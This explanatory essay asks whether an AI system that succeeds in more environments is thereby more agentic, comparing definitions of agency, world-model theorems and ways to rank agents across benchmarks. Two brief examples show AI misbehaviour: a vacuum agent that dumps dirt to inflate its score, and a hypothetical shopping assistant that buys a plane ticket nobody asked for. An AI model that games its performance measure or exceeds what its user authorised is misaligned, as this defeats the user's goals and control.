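# Generality and agency in AI: does success in more environments make a system more agentic?

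## What do "general" and "agentic" mean for an AI system?

Generality, or breadth, is the range of environments or tasks in which an AI system reaches a stated level of performance. A system is agentic, or has agency, to the degree that it pursues goals through its own actions without being told each step. A program that only plays chess has very little generality, however well it plays. A program that answers questions on tax law, cooking and algebra is much more general, but how agentic it is depends on what it can do besides answer.

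Researchers have not settled how generality and agency relate. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a definition under which success in a wider range of environments counts towards a system's agency. They also call agency conceptually distinct from generality. Whether these claims are consistent depends on what "general" and "agentic" mean, and both terms come from an older, simpler picture of an agent.

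### The loop of agent and environment

Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and places the crosses. At each turn it receives an observation, which is the contents of the nine squares. Its action is to choose an empty square for its next cross. After the opponent moves, the program receives a new observation. When the game ends it receives a reward, say 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. The environment is everything outside the program that turns its actions into observations and rewards, including the opponent. If a careful player replaces a beginner, the program faces a different environment even though the rules stay the same.

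What counts as success is also part of the environment. Russell and Norvig call it the performance measure in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, and illustrate its importance with a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the designer scores the cleaner by how much dirt it sucks up, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. Scoring it by how much of the floor is clean at each moment removes that incentive. Russell and Norvig also insist that the measure should be based on the state of the environment, not on the agent's opinion of its own performance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same point in its engineering guidance on testing agents. A flight-booking system may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

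Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, whose sensor is a thermometer, whose actuator is the heater's switch, and whose environment is the room. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explicitly calls a thermostat an agent and places it at the simple end of a range that includes teams of mobile robots and, at the complex end, society. The thermostat has a preference for a pleasant room only in the sense that its designer built one in.

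### From "is it an agent?" to "how agentic is it?"

Russell and Norvig offer their definition of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. It includes thermostats, so it does not sort systems into useful groups, and they did not intend it to. They note that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Franklin and Graesser (1996) went further in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointing out that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output.

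Franklin and Graesser proposed a stricter definition, under which an autonomous agent must also act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and stops, and its output doesn't normally affect its later input. The thermostat still qualifies, as does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, but conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful and suggested dividing it by further properties such as learning, mobility and communication. They also observed that a system is an agent only relative to some environment. For example, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

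The alternative is to ask how agentic a system is. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces this idea to 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency (autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response, initiative) from a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Bent finds that recent frameworks have largely converged on a spectrum with several dimensions. Alongside this convergence, recent literature increasingly prefers the adjective "agentic" to the noun "agent", according to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Asking about degree allows two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent to agree that a system which plans and books a week's travel has more agency than a thermostat.

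Bent would keep a threshold for agency and grade only the systems that meet three minimum requirements: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some persistent awareness of the environment's state. Basic chatbots fall below that threshold. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, is stricter about how a system produces its behaviour. A Kubernetes operator is a program that watches a group of servers and applies preset corrections when they drift from the desired state. Foster does not count it as an agent, because its developers fixed its responses in advance. But he too describes a continuum, which runs from a fixed procedure, through a policy with adjustable parameters and then a planner, to a system that works out open-ended courses of action for itself. Each step shifts more of the decision about what to do from the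 designer to the running system.

The field still has no common definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition is about independence from the user and Anthropic's is about control over the method, and a system could have a lot of one but little of the other.

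### Two accounts of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the example of compiling a literature review to illustrate how one system can be more agentic than another. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It looks through related work on the internet and compiles the review, and the user neither has to specify which papers are relevant nor gets the chance to. The task is the same in both cases, but the user makes fewer of the decisions with the more agentic system.

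Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it, such as when it is given only a topic. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which the system is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. A reviewer that chooses its next paper based on the last one does this to a small degree.

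Breadth is not on the list, so the more agentic literature reviewer would still be more agentic even if it could only review literature.

In the sense that matters for agency, autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. Chan and colleagues don't list it by name either, but they say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They don't treat autonomy as the whole of agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay within the factory and affect only the thing they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without agency. If agency is a matter of degree, it seems safer to say that these robots have little agency. Russell and Norvig use the word "autonomy" differently. For them, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it perceives for itself. By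 that standard, a robot repeating a programmed weld has almost no autonomy, however long it runs unattended.

Shavit and colleagues use the word "agenticness" for degree of agency. They define it as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and they break it down into four components:

- Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a human to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
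- Environmental complexity: how complex the environments are in which the system can achieve the goal, for instance whether they cross domains, involve several parties, run over a long time or call for several tools.
- Adaptability: how well the system copes with novel or unexpected circumstances.
- Independent execution: how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision.

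None of this requires consciousness or self-chosen goals. Shavit and colleagues mostly have in mind systems that pursue goals people set, in environments people determine. They give no formula for adding up the components, so if a system is higher on adaptability than its predecessor but lower on independent execution, we can't say which of the two is more agentic overall.

The two accounts overlap considerably. Bent pairs independent execution with directness of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning. Environmental complexity has no obvious counterpart among Chan and colleagues' characteristics. Shavit and colleagues rank a program that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess on this component. Their goal complexity component also covers range, since it includes how wide a set of goals the system can achieve. Widening a system's repertoire while changing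 nothing else therefore raises its agency on Shavit and colleagues' account, but not necessarily on Chan and colleagues'.

### Breadth at a stated level

Claims about generality mean little without a stated level of performance. Suppose a program can make legal moves in forty board games, beat a casual player at twelve of them and beat a champion at one. It is broad if the standard is legal play, but as narrow as a dedicated chess engine if the standard is beating a champion. People who disagreed about whether the program is "general" would be disagreeing about which standard to use.

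The choice of environments also matters. Russell and Norvig recommend testing an automated taxi in many simulations with different traffic, lighting and weather, because a designer who works with a single scenario may exploit its peculiarities without finding a good design for driving in general. They measure average performance over the whole class of environments, which is one of several formal measures of breadth. Generality, as defined, does not depend on supervision, so a system that reaches the required level in a hundred environments has the same breadth even if a person approves every move.

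### Model, harness and whole system

A language-model agent is a system made up of a model and the software around it. The model by itself is a trained network that turns an input into an output. Foster calls it stateless, meaning that in its basic form it keeps nothing from one request to the next, and he does not count it as an agent. Engineers build an agent by putting the model in a loop of observation and action and adding memory and tools. The software that does this is called the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic describes the harness as the part that processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns results, and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The idea is older than language models. Russell and Norvig write that an agent is an architecture plus a program, and that the architecture has to suit the program, so a program that recommends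 walking needs an architecture with legs.

Agency, then, usually belongs to the whole system. Shavit and colleagues note that developers raise language models' scores on the dimensions of agenticness by adding tools. For example, the ability to run code helps with independent execution, and web browsing helps with adaptability. The company that deploys a model can also lower the system's agency. Shavit and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant that is asked for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The deployer could have prevented this by requiring the user's explicit approval before any action. The system would have had less autonomy, but the model's knowledge and range of skills would have been the same.

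Changes to the harness can also widen a system's range. With a web browser, a language model can act on websites it could not reach before, and the user no longer has to fetch each page and paste it in. The browser increases both the system's breadth and its independence, so counting the environments in which the system now succeeds will not separate the two.

Definitions of agency differ on whether it includes breadth. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that includes it, on which an agent can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions "across multiple domains" with limited external control. Chan and colleagues leave breadth out. Shavit and colleagues count range among the components of agency but treat generality as distinct, and say that improving it may "unlock" a system's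 ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. Definitions alone therefore don't settle whether breadth is part of agency, a sign of it, or something else.

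## Why would success in more environments make a system more agentic?

Shavit and colleagues rate the system that plays any board game higher on environmental complexity than the chess-only system because it can succeed in a far greater range of environments, including chess. It therefore dominates the chess-only system, which means that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If it played forty other games well but lost at chess, each system would do better than the other somewhere, and ranking them would require deciding how much weight to give chess.

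The connection between the number of environments and complexity is less obvious. Chess is just as complicated whether or not the program playing it also knows draughts. Several of the features that Shavit and colleagues list under environmental complexity, such as long time horizons and the use of several tools, describe how demanding a single environment is, whereas the board-game example is about how many environments there are. By the example's reasoning, a chess program's environmental complexity increases when it learns noughts and crosses, a game most children can master.

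Breadth also counts toward goal complexity, which covers both the difficulty of goals and "how wide of a range of goals" the system could achieve. The example given compares a system that answers analytical questions about programming and law with a classifier that can only label the same questions by subject. Both systems deal with both subjects, so the example mostly illustrates difficulty. But each new game also widens the range of goals, because it adds the goal of winning that game. A chess program that learns draughts therefore improves on two of the four components at once, and anyone who scored the components separately and compared totals would count the same improvement twice.

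A system's range of goals and its range of environments don't always increase together. A kitchen robot might pursue a hundred goals in one kitchen, while a driverless taxi might pursue one goal in a hundred cities. The double counting from measuring both ranges is worst in domains like games, where each environment has its own win condition.

Shavit and colleagues also write that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, though greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. They describe Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an earlier generation of agentic AI, so they evidently don't think a system has to be general to be agentic.

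These claims are consistent if generality can be distinct from agency and still be part of it. A decathlete's total score is distinct from her time in the 100 metres, although the 100 metres counts towards it. But "unlock" is then an odd word, because it suggests that generality lies outside agency and sometimes makes it possible. A faster 100 metres raises the total directly, rather than making a higher total possible in certain contexts.

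### Part, evidence or precondition

The claim that broader systems are more agentic could mean that breadth is part of agency, that it is evidence of agency, or that it makes agency possible. Suppose a chess program learns draughts and we know that nothing else about it has changed. It needs as much supervision as before, plans no further ahead and copes just as badly with surprises. If breadth is part of agency, the program has become more agentic. If breadth is only evidence of agency, it hasn't, because we already know that the traits breadth would be evidence for haven't changed. If breadth only makes agency possible, the program hasn't become more agentic yet, but it may now be able to act as an agent somewhere it previously couldn't.

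Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as one of four properties that constitute AI agency, alongside autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can perceive and change its environment) and goal complexity. They grade generality from 0 to 5. Level 1 is mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, and level 2 is mastery of a closely related set of tasks, such as playing board games, so Shavit and colleagues' example is one step on this scale. They avoid double counting range because their levels of goal complexity leave it out and depend mostly on how far a system can break a goal into subgoals and balance them.

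Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a weaker case for including generality than for including the other three properties. They survey seven definitions of an agent and find autonomy, efficacy and goals of some kind in every one, but they concede that generality is not explicit in all of them, and they sometimes have to infer it. For instance, they take Shavit and colleagues' reference to behaviour that nobody has specified in advance as a sign of high generality. But AlphaGo, which plays only Go, also makes moves that nobody specified in advance, because it learned partly by playing against itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have a practical reason to record generality: regulators need to know whether a system could cause trouble in one sector or in many. This seems a good reason to include generality in a system's profile, but it doesn't show that generality is part of agency.

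Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, also count breadth as part of agency. They say that systems operating in more complex environments are more agentic, and that the range of tasks and domains is one thing that makes an environment more complex. Their list collects the factors that lead people to consider a system more agentic under existing definitions and doesn't propose a new one, so it is good evidence of how researchers use the word but not an independent reason to use it that way. Their wording also differs slightly from that of Shavit and colleagues, who require systems to succeed in a complex environment, where Kapoor and colleagues write only of *operating* in one.

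Chan, Salganik and colleagues leave breadth out of their four characteristics, and Bent mostly does too. One of Bent's five dimensions, the sophistication of a system's interaction with its environment, could include breadth, but Bent grades it mainly by what actions the system has available. A manufacturing robot with fixed routines ranks lowest, and a system that combines actions and tools in new ways to deal with unfamiliar problems ranks highest.

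The view that breadth is only a precondition for agency is harder to find on its own. Shavit and colleagues state it most clearly in their remark about unlocking, but they also support the other view. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, probably fits this view too. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and grades systems by both generality and performance. Neither measures how independently a system acts, so breadth could allow a system to act as an agent without being part of its agency.

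On the precondition view, succeeding in more environments makes a system more independent when its tasks require those environments. Suppose booking a trip involves a search engine, a payment form, a calendar and an email account, and a system can handle everything except the payment form. A person has to step in on every trip. If the system learns to handle payment forms, it can book trips alone. If it learns chess instead, it still needs help with every trip, and a count of its environments would miss that difference.

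Some definitions of agency include breadth, but the best independent argument for including it is probably that agency is a kind of capacity to achieve goals, and a capacity that works in more places is greater. However, a plumber who learns Portuguese can achieve goals she couldn't achieve before, and few people would say she has become more of an agent, only that she has become more capable. Intuitions about people may not carry over to software, which has no settled baseline of agency, but the example suggests that the argument conflates capability with agency.

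### Counting only unsupervised environments

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness in terms of achieving goals "with limited direct supervision". Perhaps that phrase should apply to all four components. Generality would then be the range of environments in which a system succeeds by any means, but success in more environments would make it more agentic only if it needed little supervision there.

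The range of environments in which a system succeeds can be very different from the range in which it succeeds with little supervision. Suppose system A succeeds in a hundred environments, but only with a person approving every action, while system B succeeds in ten on its own. A is far more general than B, but if we count only environments in which the system acts with little supervision, A scores zero and B scores ten. Counting this way makes agenticness distinct from generality, as Shavit and colleagues want. It also gives "unlock" a natural meaning, because a system that gets good at something under supervision becomes a candidate for doing it alone.

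But Shavit and colleagues put supervision in a separate component, independent execution, and don't mention it under environmental complexity. If we include it in every component, we count independence several times instead of breadth. The count also then depends heavily on the deployer. If the company running system A removes the approval step, and A performs just as well without it, A's score jumps from zero to a hundred although A has learned nothing. Some people will accept this, since a system that acts alone in a hundred environments does seem much more agentic than one that has to ask. Others will think the score now reflects company policy more than the system.

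The bigger problem is that restricting the count doesn't change the result in the board-game example. The chess program and the board-game program both play without help, so all of their environments count, and the board-game program still comes out as more agentic. The restriction makes Shavit and colleagues' account consistent, but it doesn't explain why playing forty games without help should give a program more agency than playing one.

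### When the rules change

A better explanation might be that success in many environments is a sign of something else. Legg and Hutter (2007) give a convincing thought experiment in *Universal Intelligence*. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. They use this to argue that a definition of intelligence should cover as wide a range of environments as possible.

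Legg and Hutter define intelligence, not agency. For them, an agent is anything that takes a history of observations, rewards and actions and produces the next action, and their formula measures how well it does across a vast class of computable environments. But the example also suggests an argument about agency. Suppose developers write down in advance what a program will do in every situation they expect. The program does well as long as those situations arise, but when a rule changes, its responses are wrong and a person has to rewrite them. A system that works out which actions would achieve its goal can work out different ones when the rules change. Each new environment is another chance for a script to fail, so a system that keeps succeeding as its circumstances vary is more likely to be pursuing a goal than following a script.

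Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, similarly describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it changes its prices when supply or demand changes.

Deep Blue is an awkward example for this argument, though. Legg and Hutter themselves note that chess largely reduces to brute-force search, and a program that searches possible continuations for moves that would help it win looks a lot like a program pursuing a goal. Deep Blue's engineers had fixed its knowledge of the game in advance. If it failed under new rules, this would show that it couldn't learn them, but not how well it pursued its goal under the old ones.

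Legg and Hutter also consider a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. They rate it above Deep Blue because it can pick up simple regularities in a great many environments. But it looks only one step ahead, so anyone who thinks, as Chan and colleagues do, that long-term planning tends to increase agency has at least one reason to rank Deep Blue above it. Success in many environments therefore seems to be better evidence of some parts of agency, such as coping with change, than of others, such as planning far ahead.

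### What a system has to know to keep succeeding

Two theorems make part of this argument precise. Both show that a system that succeeds across a wide range of conditions must have learned how its environment works. The idea goes back to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often summarise as saying that anything that controls a system well must have a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the original theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and the response could be the same for every state.

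Richens and Everitt's own theorem is about changes in the environment. They represent an environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. A shift is an intervention that alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as by fixing it at one value or adding a constant to it. Random mixtures of these interventions also count as shifts.

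Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, as when a forecaster can predict the weather but can't change it. They also assume that some change in the environment would change which decision is best, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment completely, and that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Under these conditions, they proved that for almost all decision problems one can reconstruct the causal network, at least for the variables that influence utility, from the agent's optimal decisions under all the shifts. If the agent has some regret δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow linearly with δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing.

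A simple bet shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose an agent must bet, without looking, on whether a cellar wall has mould, and 80% of such walls do. Before the bet, someone may scrub the wall clean, with a probability q that the agent knows. The chance of mould is then 0.8 × (1 − q). A good bettor bets on mould until q reaches 0.375, where the chance is one half, and bets against it for any higher q. An observer who sees only that the bets switch at q = 0.375 can work out the 80% figure. Interventions on possible causes reveal the arrows in a similar way. For example, news that someone has dried the wall can change a good bettor's decision only if damp causes mould.

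Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to see what works, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases relate to one another and to their symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge.

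This supports the idea that coping with many environments is evidence of something deeper than a script. But the theorem requires the agent to do well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and no practical test suite could cover that. Richens and Everitt expect that one could still recover some causal knowledge from an agent robust to fewer shifts. Their assumption about decisions also excludes most of what people now call agents, because a system that plays a game or uses a website affects its later situation with every move. They expect the result to extend to such cases, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequential decisions.

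In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the goal rather than the environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. The environment has no built-in reward, so the agent can be given many different goals. A simple goal is to reach some state, either immediately or eventually. More complex goals combine several simple goals in sequence or let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

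The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It needs only to achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is now a failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that one can then use the agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

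The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses, since its choice is evidence about which is more likely to succeed. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.03 at depth 501. Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate, so even with a failure rate of 90%, the bound at depth 501 is 0.1.

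Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random experience and then extracted a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the models' average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. So the result doesn't seem to depend on the agent being reliable at everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings where the agent can't see the whole state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

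A second theorem in Richens and colleagues' paper covers agents that must meet every goal immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for all goals of this kind, its choices don't usefully narrow down the environment's transition probabilities. It can therefore achieve an enormous range of goals without needing a world model. The main theorem concerns deep goals, which take many steps, but it doesn't require success at all of them because the proof uses only a small set. The length of the goals matters more here than their number, so counting the goals a system can achieve would be a poor way to measure its agency.

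The two papers are also relevant to the double counting in Shavit and colleagues' definition, which counts both a range of goals and a range of environments. Richens and colleagues combine their result with Richens and Everitt's to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if two quantities in an environment change together because one causes the other, an agent only needs to know how they change together to achieve goals in that environment. If someone intervenes on one of them, the agent also needs to know which is the cause. A wide range of environments is therefore stronger evidence of understanding than a wide range of goals, and treating them as interchangeable would be a mistake.

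The two theorems give good reason to think that sufficiently broad success requires knowledge, but it takes a further argument to get from knowledge to agency. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a world model is present in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses the model to plan. Having a world model is also not the same as being an agent. Some researchers propose building passive oracles, which are essentially world models, precisely to avoid building agents. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers classification, so it applies even to a system that only labels medical scans, provided it stays accurate under enough shifts. In both theorems the goal comes from outside the system, and both would hold just as well if a person approved every action.

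### Fifty specialists

Suppose a developer collects fifty programs, each expert at a different board game, and adds a router, a few lines of code that read the name of the game and start the matching program. The combined system plays all fifty games expertly, so it dominates each specialist. By the reasoning of the board-game example, it therefore has greater environmental complexity than any of them, and it can achieve a wider range of goals. But it is no more adaptive than they are. If someone changes the rules of chess, the router still starts the same chess program, which fails just as it would have on its own.

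Legg and Hutter raise a similar problem for the idea of giving IQ tests to computers. These tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering common IQ questions. This is a safe assumption about a human, but a computer could be just such a collection and get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. They also discuss an older objection to the Turing test, that a machine could pass by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and note that the objection applies to any test that considers only a system's external behaviour.

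The router is a serious problem for the view that breadth is evidence of agency. That argument depended on each new environment being another chance for a script to fail, and there is no such chance if a developer writes a new script for each environment. Fifty successes are then about as much evidence of agency as one. Someone who thinks that breadth is part of agency can accept that the combined system is more agentic. On Shavit and colleagues' account, it gains on environmental complexity and goal complexity but not on adaptability or independent execution, and perhaps this is the right description of it. But this implies that a developer can make a system more agentic by adding more programs, which seems to have little to do with how the system pursues goals.

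The world-model theorems don't rule the router out either. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out, work of this kind treats an agent as a mapping from a known task or domain to a policy, and a router is such a mapping. Fifty entries would be far too few to meet the theorems' conditions. But the theorems hold however the agent came about, so they would also apply to a vast router whose builders had worked out the right policy for every case. One could extract an accurate world model from its choices, although the builders would have done all the learning. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the label, so the agent must rely only on its own experience and keep whatever it knows about its environment in memory. This is harder for a router, which would have to recognise the game from the way play unfolds, but it could still do so with a fifty-way classifier.

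The natural reply is to test the system on held-out environments, which neither the system nor its developers saw during development. The router has no program for a fifty-first game, so it would fail. Kapoor and colleagues recommend something similar for testing AI agents in general. They distinguish four levels of generality and argue that the right kind of held-out sample depends on the level the developer is aiming for. They warn that without proper held-out samples, developers can take shortcuts without meaning to.

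This reply works against the router, but it also changes what we are measuring. Suppose the router plays fifty familiar games and none of ten held-out ones, while a learning program plays five familiar games and six of the held-out ones. The router succeeds in 50 environments and the learner in 11. Most people would probably still rank the learner higher, but they would be ranking the systems by how well they cope with novelty, which Shavit and colleagues list separately as adaptability. The held-out games test adaptability, and the number of familiar games each system can play no longer affects the ranking.

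Held-out games can also mislead. If the fifty-first game is a minor variant of chess, a slightly better router could send it to the chess program and do reasonably well. A good result might then mean only that the new game resembled an old one, so testers need some idea of how different the held-out environments are. The test also doesn't account for supervision. A system could learn the fifty-first game within a few moves while a person approved each move, and it would score the same as if it had played alone.

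## How can two systems be ranked by the environments in which they succeed?

The two programs in Shavit and colleagues' board-game example are easy to compare because the board-game program can do everything the chess program can. More often, each system does better than the other in some environments. To rank such a pair, someone has to decide what counts as success, how scores in different environments compare, and how much each environment matters. Ranking methods differ mainly in how many of these decisions they require.

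An invented example shows how much the decisions matter. Three systems play five games, each scored from 0 for hopeless play to 1 for the best possible play. A is a chess specialist. B is a generalist that plays every game well but none perfectly. C plays two small games, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, perfectly but plays the other three poorly.

| System | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Checkers | Chess | Go |
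|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, generalist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, small-games player | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

### Comparing sets of environments

Set inclusion, the method that requires the fewest assumptions, ranks one system above another only if the first succeeds in every environment where the second does and in at least one more. If success means a score of at least 0.8, A succeeds only at chess, C succeeds at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and B succeeds at all five games, so B ranks above both. A and C have no successes in common, so set inclusion doesn't rank them against each other.

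A ranking that leaves some pairs of systems unranked is a partial order. A full leaderboard requires a total order, which ranks every pair. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) defines a ranking of agents as a total order.

Even set inclusion requires a success threshold. If we raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, B no longer succeeds in any environment, so it ranks below both A and C even though no system has changed how it plays.

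We could avoid the threshold by comparing the scores directly and ranking one system above another only if the first dominates the second. But then we can't rank any of the three pairs. For example, B is far better than A at four games, but A is 0.1 better at chess, so B doesn't dominate A. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, so A, B and C are all Pareto optimal among the three. The same paper points out that a significant gain in many environments may be desirable even if it comes with a small loss in a few, which is a reason to consider methods that allow trade-offs.

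Adding environments makes dominance rarer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if the list includes every computable environment, roughly every one that a computer program could simulate, then no policy dominates any other. The proof uses "buddy environments". Suppose two policies choose different actions after the same history. Then there is an environment that leads up to that point, gives full reward forever after the first policy's action, and gives none forever after any other. The second policy does worse there, so it can't dominate the first.

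For example, a version of chess could give a player an immediate win for making the chess specialist's favourite first move and an immediate loss for any other. A better player who prefers another opening would lose. This game is contrived but computable, so a claim that one system dominates another must refer to a limited list of environments that someone has chosen.

Dominance is still useful where it holds, because counting successes, averaging scores and adding up scores with positive weights will never put the dominant system lower on the same list of environments. This is why the board-game example seems so uncontroversial. It is also why we can't infer from the example which of these methods Shavit and colleagues would use for pairs on which the methods disagree, such as A and C.

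### Counting environments above a threshold

Counting ranks systems by how many environments they succeed in, regardless of which ones. At a threshold of 0.8, B succeeds in five games, C in two and A in one. C now ranks above A because counting gives every game equal weight, so C's successes in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four outweigh A's success in chess.

Counting is as sensitive to the threshold as set inclusion is. At 0.95 the counts are two for C, one for A and none for B. Counting also ignores everything about a score except whether it reaches the threshold. C gets no more credit for its 0.2 at checkers than A gets for its 0, and a system that scored 0.79 at every game would rank below the chess specialist at a threshold of 0.8. Reporting the counts at every threshold would be more informative. They would reflect that B is good at every game but not excellent at any, since B leads at any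 threshold above 0 and up to 0.9 and comes last at any higher one.

### Averaging scores

Taking the mean avoids the threshold and uses the whole score. The means are 0.90 for B, 0.46 for C and 0.20 for A. B's small shortfalls now lower its score only slightly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking by the arithmetic mean as the prevailing approach in AI benchmarking.

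Taking the mean treats a gain of 0.1 as worth the same in every environment. All the games in the invented example use the same scale, but real environments have their own units. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of 57 Atari games, a system's result in each game is its average in-game score, and a hundred points may be an excellent score in one game and a trivial one in another. If we scored chess in the invented example from 0 to 100 and left the other games on a scale from 0 to 1, A would have a mean of 20, ahead of B with 18.7 and C with 2.4. To keep differences in units from distorting the mean, evaluators first convert the scores to a common scale, but choosing the conversion means deciding how much a given improvement in each game is worth.

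### Letting the environments vote

Voting methods avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the systems in each environment. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) lists among their benefits that they need no score normalisation. In the simplest version, each game counts as one vote for whichever of two systems scores higher. B beats A by four votes to one and C by three to two, and C beats A by three to one with a tie at Go. This gives the order B, C, A, which matches the order from the plain means and would not change if we recorded chess on a scale from 0 to 100.

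However, majority voting can produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found one in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records several measures of language models' performance in 57 subjects. They compared GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on formal logic, using accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles can also occur when the voters are environments.

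Ranking systems by their average place avoids cycles, but adding new systems can reverse the order of two existing ones. In the invented example, B's average place is 1.6 and C's is 1.9, so B leads. If two more small-games players join, each scoring 0.95 at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and 0 at everything else, they come between C and B in those two games and push B down to fourth place in both. B's average place becomes 2.4 and C's becomes 2.1 (counting ties as the average of the places they share), so C overtakes B although neither has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding a model could reverse the order of two existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

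These are examples of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. We might want such a rule to respect unanimous preferences, to compare any two candidates using only the voters' views of those two, and not to let one voter always decide. Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this for every possible combination of rankings.

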